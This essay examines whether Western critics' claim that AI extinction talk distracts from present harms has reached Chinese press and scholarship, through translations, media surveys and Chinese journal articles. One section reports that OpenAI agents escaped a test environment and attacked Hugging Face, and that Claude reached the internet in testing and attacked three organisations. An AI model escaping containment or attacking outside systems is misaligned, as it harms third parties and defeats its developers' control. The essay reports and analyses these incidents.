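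They doubt that companies steer discussion towards the future. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks. They suggest that a company that wanted everyone to talk about danger would be unlikely to do that. On legislation, they cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

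The reply about investment is good, although fear could still have added to the investment that ChatGPT set off. The reply about framing is weaker, because a company can silence its staff about specific failures while its chief executive talks publicly about distant ones. The reconstruction also makes the argument harder to defend than necessary by requiring critics to prove all four effects, when any one would be enough if it took attention away from present harms.

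Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that more attention for one problem need not leave less for another. They concede that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing biased and toxic material from training data makes sense as a remedy for present harms but may do little to prevent extinction. They conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", which is a weaker claim than that it is false. Risto Uuk, the second author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

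### Laws, searches and grants in 2023

Part of their evidence comes from a review of policy, attention and funding that Erich Grunewald compiled in late 2023. Grunewald worked in AI governance and was closer to the people who fear extinction than to their critics. The data are old, but they cover the months just after the two open letters, when one might expect any distraction to be clearest.

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as more distant dangers. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, election interference and workers' rights. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November fits the distraction argument better. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and the fourth combined democracy, human rights and fairness. Grunewald argues that international meetings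 naturally take up global dangers, just as governments hold summits on climate change and not on litter. That is reasonable, but a summit also affects what ministers work on afterwards.

Grunewald also used Google data to estimate how searches for other topics changed with searches about extinction risk, after accounting for general interest in AI. When searches about extinction risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity normally varies), searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations and those for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and those for AI ethics by 0.1. Most other topics showed no clear change.

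Another factor that influenced both sets of searches could have produced these figures, and most copyright searches may have nothing to do with AI. The rise in searches for Bender is also hard to interpret. Journalists writing about doomsday needed critics to quote, and readers who looked up Bender for that reason were not necessarily reading about present harms such as wrongful arrests.

The critics' organisations still received large grants after the pause letter. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years and Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1.1 million over two. Both grants were larger per year than the foundation's previous grants to them. But foundations plan slowly, so grants made five months after the letter don't rule out a later decline in funding.

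News outlets also covered other AI risks more than existential ones. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from 16,312 English-language articles, published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, behind societal, legal, content-safety and cognitive risks. Only environmental risks ranked lower, although critics have warned about AI's energy use since 2021. The count does not show what journalists would have written about if nobody had mentioned extinction.

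Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) still think that speculation about existential risk from AI hinders regulation of the harms AI does now. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk and found bold claims with little support, and little attention to infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. As signs of the speculation's influence, they cite a speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning, and the same Californian bill that Swoboda and colleagues cite for the opposite view. The bill failed after legislators had spent months on it, and nobody knows what they would otherwise have done with that time. The review examined the assumptions in academic papers and did not measure attention, money or laws, so it supports the complaint that the literature is speculative better than the claim that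 it distracts.

### The lack of Chinese evidence

No comparable experiment with Chinese participants seems to exist, although a Chinese-language journal may have published one. The closest study, *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), asked people in China and Germany which developments in AI they found risky, but did not test whether fear of one danger reduces concern about another. Scholars have also compared American and Chinese news about AI, but Allaham and colleagues note that such studies mostly describe the general discussion and seldom focus on risks.

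The results above are Western and may not transfer to China. Chinese readers may have already seen a different mix of warnings, and may trust newspapers and companies more or less than Western readers do. The political part of the argument transfers even less easily, because it concerns lobbyists, elected legislators and private foundations. If the Chinese government neglects a present harm, the reason may have nothing to do with extinction talk. A Chinese author who claims extinction talk distracts Chinese regulators would need evidence from China, which the Western critics cannot supply.

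### The claim that AI's abilities are hype

Progress in mathematics has weakened the claim that AI cannot do what its makers say. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked language models for failing to multiply numbers reliably. In mid-2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In the second half of 2026 AI systems, or mathematicians relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open research problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859.

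The largest batch came from OpenAI in early October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave a model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372 of them. The model solved 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%. The results took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing each. Only 21% were counterexamples, which are single cases that disprove a general statement.

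For 42% of the results there is also a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This partly answers Bender and Alex Hanna's 2024 complaint that outsiders could not verify what companies said about their models, because anyone can run the Lean checker without trusting OpenAI or knowing what it trained the model on. But some secrecy remains. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs came with the instructions the model had received.

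It is no longer reasonable, then, to dismiss current AI as a machine that only produces fluent text. But mathematical ability is only one part of the case for extinction risk. A system would also have to act against people's wishes and get past their attempts to stop it. A model can prove theorems without doing either, so someone could accept every proof and still think extinction very unlikely. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results, though he expected some to follow once mathematicians had absorbed the ideas.

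### Agents that left their test environments

Events in the summer of 2026 are more directly relevant to control. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken out of a test environment. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Anthropic's Claude also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The European Commission asked both companies for information in October and was preparing formal investigations in December.

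The breaches are present harms, but they happened because AI agents acted outside the limits their developers set, which is how most stories about losing control of AI begin. The division between present harm and future risk is also awkward to apply in law. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during tests, so lawyers doubt that the Commission can punish the companies under it. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A simple reading of the distraction argument suggests that regulators should look only at products already on sale, but a regulator who did so would have missed these attacks, which harmed outsiders.

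The breaches also weaken the "checkpoints" argument, a common reason for calm that Swoboda and colleagues describe. It holds that people can stop a dangerous system at several stages, for instance by refusing it access to infrastructure or by switching it off. That assumes somebody decides what access the system gets. In these cases the agents reached external networks though nobody had decided to let them attack.

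A sceptic can still call this ordinary corporate negligence, as Cal Newport does. That may well be accurate, but careless companies are also part of what worries people who fear extinction. Breaking into four organisations is very far from killing everyone, and the incidents are not enough to establish how probable extinction is. They only make it harder to call loss of control imaginary. The news has also reached Chinese readers through Jiemian (界面), which published *欧盟拟就AI智能体逃逸事件正式调查Anthropic和OpenAI* (2026) on 5 December. Its headline uses the word 逃逸, "escape", for what the agents did.

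### What better AI leaves unchanged

Several of the critics' claims do not depend on how capable AI is. A company could build a model that proves the Riemann hypothesis and still underpay the people who filter violent material out of its data. More capable AI may even make unfair hiring software more common, since more employers will buy a system that works. The claims about motive also remain partly valid, because a company can profit from a true warning.

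The charge of "distraction" has changed most, because it implies that extinction gets more attention than it deserves. When extinction looked like fantasy, any time spent on it seemed wasted. If the danger is real, time taken from work on discrimination might be well spent, and critics have to argue that discrimination deserves it more. Grunewald argued similarly in 2023 that the two sides would stop arguing about distraction if they could agree on the size of the risks. Calling superintelligence a marketing story was a defensible guess in a Chinese article from that year, but an author who repeats the claim in December 2026 has to account for a good deal of evidence against it.

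## Translations and press coverage in China

Chinese readers can find the distraction argument in their own language. Fortune China, the Chinese-language site of the American business magazine Fortune, reported it in June 2023, four days after the extinction statement came out. One of Émile Torres's attacks on longtermism has been translated into Chinese, and several of the critics' books have Chinese editions. But these texts tend to include either the charge of distraction or the names of the critics, not both.

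### An anonymous charge in Fortune China

Fortune's English report, *Sam Altman and other technologists warn* (Bove, 2023), appeared on 30 May 2023, the day of the statement. Most of it covers the signatories and their fears, and two sentences cover objections. Some experts, Bove writes, think it counterproductive to discuss future existential risks while misinformation and bias are already doing damage. Others think chief executives like Altman talk about existential risk to distract from those problems, such as the spread of fake news just before an important election year.

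The Chinese version of Bove (2023) followed on 3 June, with the English text below it on the same page. It includes both sentences, with some changes of wording:

| English | Chinese | Literal meaning of the Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| existential risks | 灭绝风险 | extinction risks |
| counter-productive | 只会适得其反 | can only backfire |
| trying to distract from | 之所以……是为了转移……注意力 | the reason they do it is to divert attention |
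| just in time for a pivotal election year | 关键的大选年时……及时传播 | timely spread in the pivotal election year |

The first change narrows the subject, since existential risk also includes disasters that ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone. The second and third make the criticism a little harsher, because the Chinese construction gives diversion as the reason for speaking at all, while an executive who is "trying to distract" may have other motives as well. The fourth is a mistake, since Bove meant that AI had begun to help spread fake news just as an election year was approaching. In the Chinese, AI has already helped fake news to spread promptly during the election year, although the American presidential election was still 17 months away. The changes look like a hurried translator's slips and show no clear intention to change the argument.

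Neither version names a critic, so the translator did not remove any names. The Chinese article is an unattributed relay, a text that passes on an argument from a Western source without attributing it to anyone. It also includes very little of the argument. Bove lists misinformation, bias and fake news as present harms but does not mention exploited labour, the concentration of power or longtermism. Chinese readers learn that some people suspect the executives' motives, but they get hardly any of the reasons that Gebru, Bender and the others give. If one of those readers later repeats the suspicion in an article, nobody will be able to tell from the text that it started with the Western critics.

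### Seven missing paragraphs

Bove's English report has twelve paragraphs. A saved copy of the Fortune China page has a Chinese version of only five. The missing seven are:

- the opening, in which technologists and business leaders warn of a threat comparable to nuclear war and pandemics;
- the one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety that the article is about;
- Altman's warning to Congress that regulation was lagging behind the technology;
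- a comparison with the March pause letter, which Hinton had not signed because he thought competition between the United States and China made a pause unrealistic;
- Hinton's remark that if people in America stopped working on AI, people in China would not;
- the reply of AI's "doomsayers", who fear that superintelligence is closer than many believe;
- Hinton's closing words, "This is not science fiction."

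Two of these paragraphs mention rivalry with China, which might make a reader suspect censorship. The sixth responds to people who make the distraction argument, so omitting it could also look like an attempt to favor their side.

The layout suggests that the statement was lost by accident. There are extra blank lines where the paragraphs should be, and the sentence that introduces the statement ends in a colon with nothing after it. An editor who had cut the statement on purpose would surely have rewritten that sentence, and would have had little reason to remove the words the article reports. Hinton's remark about China also remains in the English text further down the page.

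In two later articles on the same site, the Chinese text covers every paragraph of the English original, which appears on the same page. One is Ahmed (2026), in *人工智能*, a profile of Kate Crawford. The other is Fortune China's *奥尔特曼认为AI奇点已至,但有专家称智能体入侵Hugging Face仍不足为证* (2026), a report on Altman's claim that the "singularity", the point at which AI surpasses humans, has arrived. Both appeared three years after the article on the extinction statement, so they are imperfect evidence of what the site did in 2023, but the seven missing paragraphs were most likely lost when someone saved the page, and the first readers probably saw all twelve. A second copy from 2023 would settle the matter. Until one is found, the gaps are not evidence that Fortune China censored the article or hid the reply to the critics.

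### Crawford without the distraction argument

Crawford argued in 2016 that fear of superintelligent machines was a distraction from inequality. Ahmed's profile, published in April 2026, would have been a natural place for Chinese readers to learn of this argument, but neither language version includes it.

The profile covers Crawford's appearance at the Mobile World Congress, a large technology fair in Barcelona, and a 24-metre mural on the history of technology and power that she made with the artist Vladan Joler. Crawford asks who sets the rules for AI agents. She describes a "shell game" in which the designer, the company that deploys an agent, the business customer and the end user can each say someone else is responsible, and she wants systems that trace every decision to somebody. She also warns that agents that can read deleted pictures and unsent drafts would upend privacy.

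These harms are present or very near, and critics want regulators to work on harms of this sort. But Crawford does not say in the profile that talk of extinction gets in the way, so it is not a named citation of the distraction argument. The Chinese headline, roughly "AI: achievement in one hand, deadly danger in the other", is also slightly misleading about where she stands, and the line below it describes the article as a scholar's warning about risk. Someone who knew Crawford only from this page might take her for an ally of the people who signed the extinction statement.

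The July article contains a charge about motives, again without a named source. It appeared shortly after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and mentions that some people called the incident a marketing stunt. The translator renders "labeled" as 斥为, "denounced as". Where the English says "doomerism" has prevailed in recent years, the translator uses 甚嚣尘上, an idiom for a clamour that the speaker usually dislikes. Both choices make the Chinese slightly less sympathetic to people who fear AI.

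Fortune China names one sceptic, Brian Jackson, a research director at the Canadian firm Info-Tech Research Group. Jackson says that the agents were still carrying out a task people had given them, that they had not begun to set their own goals or sustain themselves, and that OpenAI could still shut them down. His argument is about what the attack proves, and it could be right whatever OpenAI's motives were. The anonymous charge is closer to the Western critics' claim that frightening stories make a product look powerful, but it omits their other claim, that the stories draw attention away from present harms. That second complaint would be odd here, since the agents really did attack another company.

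### Torres in Chinese, and the critics' books

*了解“长期主义”* (Torres, 2022) is a much fuller piece of Western criticism. It is a Chinese translation by 許顓頊 (Xu Zhuanxu) of an essay that Torres published in the American magazine Salon in August 2022. It lists no publisher or readership figures and looks like the work of a volunteer. The translator puts the English in brackets after most technical terms and many ordinary phrases, which makes the text slow to read but could help a Chinese student find the original debate.

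The translation includes Torres's objection to weighing today's poor against future digital people. The estimate of their number used here, 10^45, comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, the best-known advocate of longtermism. Torres also quotes Nick Beckstead, one of longtermism's founders, who found it plausible that saving a life in a rich country matters substantially more than saving one in a poor country, because richer countries innovate more and their workers are more productive. A Chinese writer could use these passages to present longtermism as an ideology of the rich West.

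In one passage, Torres notes that MacAskill had moved from calling the far future "the key priority" of our time to calling it "a key priority". Chinese has no articles, so the translator uses 那 ("that") for "the" and 一个 ("one") for "a", and adds the English both times. Without the English, many readers would miss MacAskill's concession and think longtermism more extreme than its advocates now say it is.

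The essay came out three months before ChatGPT, however, so it could not address the warnings of 2023. It mentions artificial general intelligence mainly as MacAskill's suggestion for replacing human researchers if the population shrinks. A reader could learn from Torres to distrust longtermists but would have to work out alone how this relates to Altman signing the extinction statement.

Chinese readers can also meet the critics by name in books. The Taiwanese bookseller Tenlong lists an edition of *AI Snake Oil* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) in simplified characters, the script of mainland China. Its Chinese title calls AI 万金油, an ointment used for all sorts of complaints. The word suggests something supposedly good for everything, which is kinder than "snake oil". Tenlong's own provisional translation of the English title is blunter, using 騙局, "scam". The Chinese edition also replaces the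 original subtitle, about what AI can and cannot do, with "commercial illusions and technological frenzy", which presents the book more as an attack on hype than as a guide.

Tenlong also lists a simplified-character edition of *Empire of AI* (Hao, 2025), a critical history of OpenAI by the journalist Karen Hao. In Taiwan, the bookseller Eslite advertises the Chinese version of Crawford's *Atlas of AI* with a subtitle about how the technology industry and the state together created the myth of AI. According to the blurb, the book describes AI's toll on natural resources, labour, privacy and freedom, in places ranging from the Nevada desert to a huge artificial lake in Inner Mongolia. Some of the damage Crawford describes is therefore in China, which makes the book less convenient for a Chinese writer who wants to use it only against Silicon Valley.

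Publishers issue translations they expect to sell, so a Chinese edition does not show that anyone took up a particular argument from the book. Chinese reviews that discuss the distraction argument are hard to find.

### Why searches miss Chinese citations

Searches for 随机鹦鹉 (stochastic parrots), 格布鲁 (Gebru), 克劳福德 (Crawford) and 长期主义 (longtermism) turn up hardly any other Chinese pages on the subject. This is only weak evidence that such pages are not prominent, because general search engines cover the Chinese web poorly. Much Chinese writing on AI appears on WeChat, the country's main messaging and publishing app, and outside search engines index little of it.

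Translated names and terms also make the coverage hard to search. Crawford is 克劳福德 in Fortune China but 克勞馥 at Eslite, so a search for one name misses the other. Fortune China wrote Altman's name as 奥特曼 in 2023 and 奥尔特曼 in 2026. Existential risk is 灭绝风险 in the article on the extinction statement and 存在风险 in the translation of Torres. 长期主义 (longtermism) is also a popular business slogan for patient investment, so searching for it brings up many pages unrelated to philosophy.

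The seemingly obvious search term, 转移注意力 ("to divert attention"), would miss one of the clearest Chinese examples of the argument if searched as an exact phrase. In Fortune China's sentence, the words for "people's" and "from AI's current problems" come between the verb 转移 and the noun 注意力.

### How Chinese media received four Western warnings

There is better evidence on the reception of the warnings themselves. For Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, collected 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western essays that predict superintelligent AI within a few years:

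- *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, calls for an American "Manhattan Project" to stay ahead. It drew 13 Chinese articles, some of them a year late, when Aschenbrenner's hedge fund was doing well.
- *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states may deter one another from building superintelligence. It drew six.
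- *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario of a race between the United States and China. It drew more than 20.
- *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, sets out the main dangers of powerful AI and possible defences. It also drew more than 20.

Duff classed 85% of the sources as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay's content. Most had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more. Duff estimates that total readership was probably over a million for *AI 2027* and *The Adolescence of Technology*, and in the hundreds of thousands for the other two. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, discussions of Amodei's essay reached nearly 280,000 views. One user there compared humanity to passengers discussing where to eat while the front of their car has already gone over a cliff.

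Even Amodei got a friendly reception, though he supports American controls on chip exports to China and describes the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. AI Era (新智元), a WeChat account with millions of followers, published an earnest summary of his essay that called him "gentle and elegant."

These figures make it hard to believe that the Chinese technology press routinely dismisses extreme warnings as an American trick. They are much weaker evidence on whether it uses the distraction argument. Since 85% of the 61 sources were neutral, only about nine took a position, and Duff does not say how many of those were hostile or what they objected to. A hostile writer might doubt the timetable, resent the portrayal of China, suspect the author's motives or think that present harms should come first, and only the last two objections are close to what the Western critics argue.

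Duff looked for coverage of people who give warnings, so a Chinese article about Gebru's reply to the pause letter would not have been in the sample. All four essays also appeared after 2023, the year the argument over the two open letters peaked. A smaller weakness is that the readership figures count someone who reads three summaries of *AI 2027* three times.

Duff thinks the coverage could influence policy. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI regulation, has described how Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers take in foreign debates and bring them into rulemaking. The distraction argument could reach regulators in the same way. Showing that it has would require tracing it from a translation to a regulator, which Duff did not set out to do.

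### What Chinese editors leave out

Competition between the United States and China is a central subject of all four essays, but only 43% of Duff's sources mentioned it. The share was 60% for *AI 2027* and 18% for *The Adolescence of Technology*. Some translations also changed or removed references to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). A headhunting firm made a small change, replacing "CCP" with "large state entities". Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a financial news provider, made a larger one. It translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the party as a threat.

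Duff attributes most of these omissions to individual writers and editors, because the original essays are freely accessible in China and some sources discuss the passages about China openly. Duff also suggests that readers are more interested in technology than in geopolitics. That could explain why a short summary skips the subject, but self-censorship better explains why somebody would translate almost a whole essay, including its general discussion of authoritarian misuse, and remove the one paragraph about the Chinese Communist Party.

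An earlier LessWrong post, which Duff cites, reached a similar conclusion from nine Chinese items on *AI 2027*, most of them from the first days after its release in April 2025. AI Era published an article in less than a day, which also ran on Sina Finance and The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state media outlet. The article's summary of the timeline did not mention China. A user on the video site Bilibili posted the first 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with two of the scenario's authors, which left out the later parts on the race with China and on AI that pursues the wrong goals. A post that called the scenario science fiction kept far more of the politics, including Taiwan, but it had only 24 views two weeks later.

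Several of the nine items said the report was 76 pages long when it has 71, which suggests that their writers copied from one another. A count of Chinese articles may therefore overstate how many people read a Western text, since ten summaries may go back to two or three people who read the original.

Self-censorship is a poor explanation for the missing critics. People who make the distraction argument accuse American executives of manipulating the public, and a Chinese editor has no obvious political reason to cut that. Bove's examples were misinformation, bias and election news, none of them about China. The argument would become more sensitive if an author applied it to Chinese companies or to surveillance by the Chinese state. It is harder to tell whether self-censorship explains small changes of wording. In the profile of Crawford, a British academic talks about destroying a "regime's"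 ability to respond to strikes, and the translator replaces "regime" with 对方, "the other side". The translator may have been politically cautious, or may have thought it read better.

### Where close reading and counting disagree

Bove's 2023 Fortune China article suggests that Chinese readers encountered the extinction warning alongside suspicion of the people giving it. Duff's figures suggest that they mostly encounter such warnings without that suspicion. Part of this difference comes from how Duff classifies articles. Bove reports the statement, two objections and Hinton's fears without taking sides, so the article would probably count as neutral under Duff's definition. Some of the articles in Duff's 85% may therefore report similar objections. Finding out how many do would require rereading them for objections attributed to others.

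Chinese outlets will name Western sceptics when they have the names, as AI Era's article on *AI 2027* shows. After describing the dramatic timeline, the article reports that some experts found the forecast neither scientific nor realistic, and cites Ali Farhadi, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, and the American journalist Kevin Roose. Farhadi, however, was objecting to the quality of the forecast and did not argue that it distracted from present harms.

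Readers on Zhihu were more suspicious than the press. Some called *AI 2027* semi-science fiction and thought its authors might be trying to influence American policy, and many complained that it was biased against China. Western critics such as Bender and Gebru also distrust the motives behind extinction warnings, but they think fear benefits the companies, while these users thought it supported a hard line on China. There is no sign that the users borrowed from the Western critics, so their argument is at most a parallel one.

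The evidence on the readership of *AI 2027* also conflicts. The LessWrong post found little engagement apart from a Zhihu discussion with about 155,000 views, whereas Duff's estimate a year later was far higher. Both may be right, because the post mainly covered the first few days and Duff had a year of articles to draw on. Neither figure shows how many people read the distraction argument, and Fortune China's page gives no readership for its 2023 article.

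## Chinese academic writing

Scholars are expected to name their sources in journal articles, so a borrowed argument should be easier to recognise there than in a news report. Web searches for Chinese scholarship on extinction risk, longtermism, effective altruism and the Western critics found about two dozen relevant articles, reports and essays. None shows signs of taking the distraction argument from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Émile Torres or their allies. Several contain parallel arguments, some predating the 2023 dispute, and quite a few take extinction risk seriously.

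The finding is firmest for two articles, by Chen Yun and Ji Weidong, because it is based on their full text and notes. For most of the others, it is based on abstracts and opening pages, which would not show a later footnote citing Gebru. The sample is also skewed, because seven of the texts come from Fudan University in Shanghai and general search engines index little of what China's large journal databases hold. The sample can therefore show that certain arguments exist in Chinese scholarship, but not how common they are or that no Chinese scholar has cited Gebru.

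### Chen Yun between utopia and doomsday

In *AI 时代的数智治理* (2026), Chen Yun, a political scientist at Fudan, looks for a humanist path between technological utopia and doomsday. The article, published in the general science journal 科技导报 (Science & Technology Review), opposes two schools of thought. Effective accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible without government regulation. Chen calls their opponents 超级对齐主义者, "superalignment-ists".

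Superalignment was originally the name of a research programme at OpenAI under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. It aimed to ensure that AI far more capable than humans would still pursue human goals. Chen uses the term for a political position whose supporters favour regulation and international cooperation and would accept slower progress for safety.

Chen judges accelerationism and superalignment by the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between value rationality, which concerns whether a goal is right, and instrumental rationality, which concerns how to reach a goal efficiently. A good society needs both. In Chen's view, accelerationism pursues efficiency and neglects human purposes. Some of its followers could accept AI replacing humanity as a step in evolution, a position Chen calls social Darwinism across species. Chen calls superalignment humanist because it puts human survival first.

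Chen's main example is the dispute at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman, who then returned with the support of Microsoft and 95% of the staff. Chen reads this as a defeat for value rationality. The example is weaker than Chen suggests, because Chen repeats a Reuters report that a model called Q* had alarmed the board but concedes in a footnote that outsiders were mostly guessing about what Q* was.

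Chen's own proposals mostly concern education and culture. Chen wants engineers to study the humanities throughout their careers, people to read for an hour a day away from screens, and algorithms to stay silent at moments of mourning. Chen also proposes a global committee to supervise AI.

Between utopia and doomsday, Chen leans toward taking doomsday theories seriously, writing that the theories are nothing to be afraid of but that dismissing them is frightening. The model for this view is *The Limits to Growth*, the Club of Rome's 1972 report, which warned that continued exponential growth would bring collapse in the first half of the twenty-first century. Chen says the collapse never came because people heard the warning and changed how they produced and lived.

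This argument is weak as it stands. The first half of the century has 24 years left, so it is too early to say that the prediction failed. If it does fail, the reason could be that people heeded a good warning or that the warning was wrong, and Chen gives no evidence for which. But the comparison makes clear that Chen thinks a warning can be useful without coming true, which is nearly the opposite of calling it a distraction.

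The fairness critics play no part in the article. Its 13 references include Weber, Kant, two books by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. For present harms Chen relies on left-wing writers on the economy, above all Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, and the French economist Cédric Durand. Both argue that capitalism is giving way to "techno-feudalism", in which technology companies live off rent as medieval lords did. Chen explains Varoufakis's vocabulary in detail:

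- Cloud fiefs are platforms such as Amazon and Google, which no longer merely take part in a market because they have become the market.
- Cloud rent is the share, sometimes 30% or more, that a platform takes from whoever sells there.
- Vassal capitalists are shopkeepers and independent developers who depend on a platform for their customers.
- The cloud proletariat consists of couriers, warehouse staff and gig workers whose work an algorithm controls.
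- Cloud serfs are ordinary users, who supply data and attention without pay.

Gebru and Bender would recognise many of these complaints, but probably not Chen's account of who profits from fear. Western critics point to the company heads who signed the warnings, whereas Chen associates such people with accelerationism, describing Altman as a commercial accelerationist and listing Elon Musk's followers among the movement's believers. Chen cites the March 2023 pause letter as a call for regulation from science and civil society but does not mention that Musk signed it. Chen also leaves out the May statement, which Altman signed. A reader would conclude that companies profit when the public ignores the danger.

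The article fits none of the three categories. It isn't even a parallel argument, because Chen never suggests that extinction warnings take attention from present harms. Chen argues that today's techno-feudalism and the future elite of upgraded "god-men" (神人) that Harari predicts are both social consequences of accelerationism. If that is right, restraining the accelerationists would help with both problems, and regulators would not have to choose between them.

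*Resilience Alignment* (2025), by Yu Guoming and Jin Liping, communication scholars at Beijing Normal University, also starts from accelerationism and superalignment. Yu and Jin regard the two camps as complementary, with development and safety as the two wheels on which AI moves forward. Both articles take up the Western quarrel between people who want to speed AI up and people who fear losing control of it, but they leave out the fairness critics, a third party in the West who distrusted both camps.

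### Ji Weidong on the ideology of Silicon Valley

Ji Weidong's *加速主義* (2026) is closer in method to the Western critics. Like Torres and Gebru, Ji explains what technology leaders want by tracing where their ideas came from. Ji is a senior law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and the essay, based on a talk at a forum in Hong Kong, appeared in the Hong Kong journal 二十一世紀 (Twenty-First Century).

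The word "accelerationism" goes back to a 1967 science fiction novel by Roger Zelazny, and the British scholar Benjamin Noys made it an academic term in 2008. The ideas come mainly from the philosopher Nick Land, who in the 1990s wanted to push capitalism and technology to their limit until the existing order dissolved. Ji describes how Land later joined forces with Curtis Yarvin, a software engineer and blogger backed by the investor Peter Thiel. Their "Dark Enlightenment" would replace democracy with a state run like a company.

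Ji argues that accelerationism, once a marginal movement, entered the White House in January 2025. Ji cites as evidence the cuts to the federal workforce under Musk, a bill in the House of Representatives to ban state regulation of AI for ten years, and the administration's AI plans of 2025 and 2026. Ji asks in the title whether accelerationism is a "Washington Consensus 2.0", a reference to the free-market policies that Washington institutions once urged on developing countries.

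One step in the essay resembles Torres's claim that people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up share a worldview. Ji distinguishes humanists, who think that consciousness and intuition set people apart from computers, from transhumanists and posthumanists, who think that everything can be computed and that silicon life may one day replace carbon life. Ji then derives both strict regulation of research and its opposite, accelerationism, from the second position. Neither Torres nor TESCREAL appears in the notes, so this is a parallel argument on a single point. Ji's derivation is also doubtful, since a person can want strict regulation for ordinary humanist reasons, as Chen does.

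Beyond that point, Ji's argument differs from that of the Western critics. Ji sets aside the literature on preventing AI's dangers because it is vast and well known, and attacks only the accelerationists. The essay does not suggest that fear of extinction serves the companies. Ji names Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the technology leaders who have merged with state power, but this fits the facts badly. Chen describes in a footnote how Anthropic refused in February 2026 to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, after which President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove its technology.

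China has a small part in the essay. Land moved to Shanghai after leaving the University of Warwick in 1998, and Ji thinks he saw the city's skyscrapers, AI conference and smart-city projects as a way out of Western modernity. Yarvin and Land also admired authoritarian development in Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai. Ji doesn't go on to ask whether rule by technical experts and algorithms causes similar problems in Chinese cities, and instead returns to Washington.

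The notes to both articles help to explain why Gebru is absent. Ji cites Gilles Deleuze, Félix Guattari and Quentin Meillassoux, as well as a left-wing accelerationist manifesto that Lan Jiang translated for the news site The Paper in 2018. Chen mentions Slavoj Žižek, Jodi Dean and Evgeny Morozov. Both authors know plenty of Western criticism of technology and capitalism, but they came to it through European philosophy and political economy. Gebru and Bender come from computer science and linguistics, and scholars who follow philosophical debates may not have come across their work.

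"Humanism" can also mean very different things in Chinese writing on AI. Han Shuifa, a philosopher at Peking University, accepts in *人工智能时代的人文主义* (2019) that a superintelligence could dominate, enslave or even eliminate humanity. Han recommends that people respond by consciously advancing their own evolution. Torres would call that transhumanism and treat it as part of the problem. Chen, who also writes as a humanist, fears that such upgrading would split humanity into gods and a useless class.

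### Parallel arguments from before 2023

Some Chinese scholars distrusted talk of superintelligence long before the two open letters. In January 2015 the American blogger Tim Urban published a long essay on the road to superintelligence, and by February a Chinese translation was circulating widely on WeChat. Wang Weilian (2015), writing from Carnegie Mellon University, responded that June in *奇点理论*. Wang complained of hand-drawn charts without real data, and asked whether singularity theory was science or junk and what the futurist Ray Kurzweil hoped to gain by promoting it.

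This was a year before Kate Crawford made the distraction argument. Wang Weilian made two of its several claims, that the danger is speculative and that the people who promote the idea of it may have ulterior motives. The second differs slightly from the Western version, because Kurzweil promotes the singularity mainly as good news.

Marxist scholars developed another parallel argument. In *Capital*, Marx distinguished machines from their use under capitalism. A machine could shorten the working day, but employers use it to lengthen the day or dismiss workers. Xiao Feng, of Jiangxi Normal University and the China Youth University of Political Studies, applies this distinction to AI in *《资本论》的机器观对理解人工智能应用的多重启示*. Xiao compares today's fear of AI with workers' earlier fear of machines and looks for the remedy in social institutions. In *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*,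 Yuan Wei (2021) likewise concludes that the mode of production decides whether AI serves or endangers society.

Wang Shuixing (2022), in *人工智能与马克思人的本质的“新确证”*, gives the argument its boldest form. Wang teaches at the School of Marxism of Jiangxi Normal University. The reasoning has four steps:

1. AI can replace most human labour, but it cannot replace human beings.
2. Talk of a singularity, the end of humanity, a useless class or total unemployment is therefore "counterfactual" (反事实性).
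3. When AI does alienate people, the social cause is its capitalist application.
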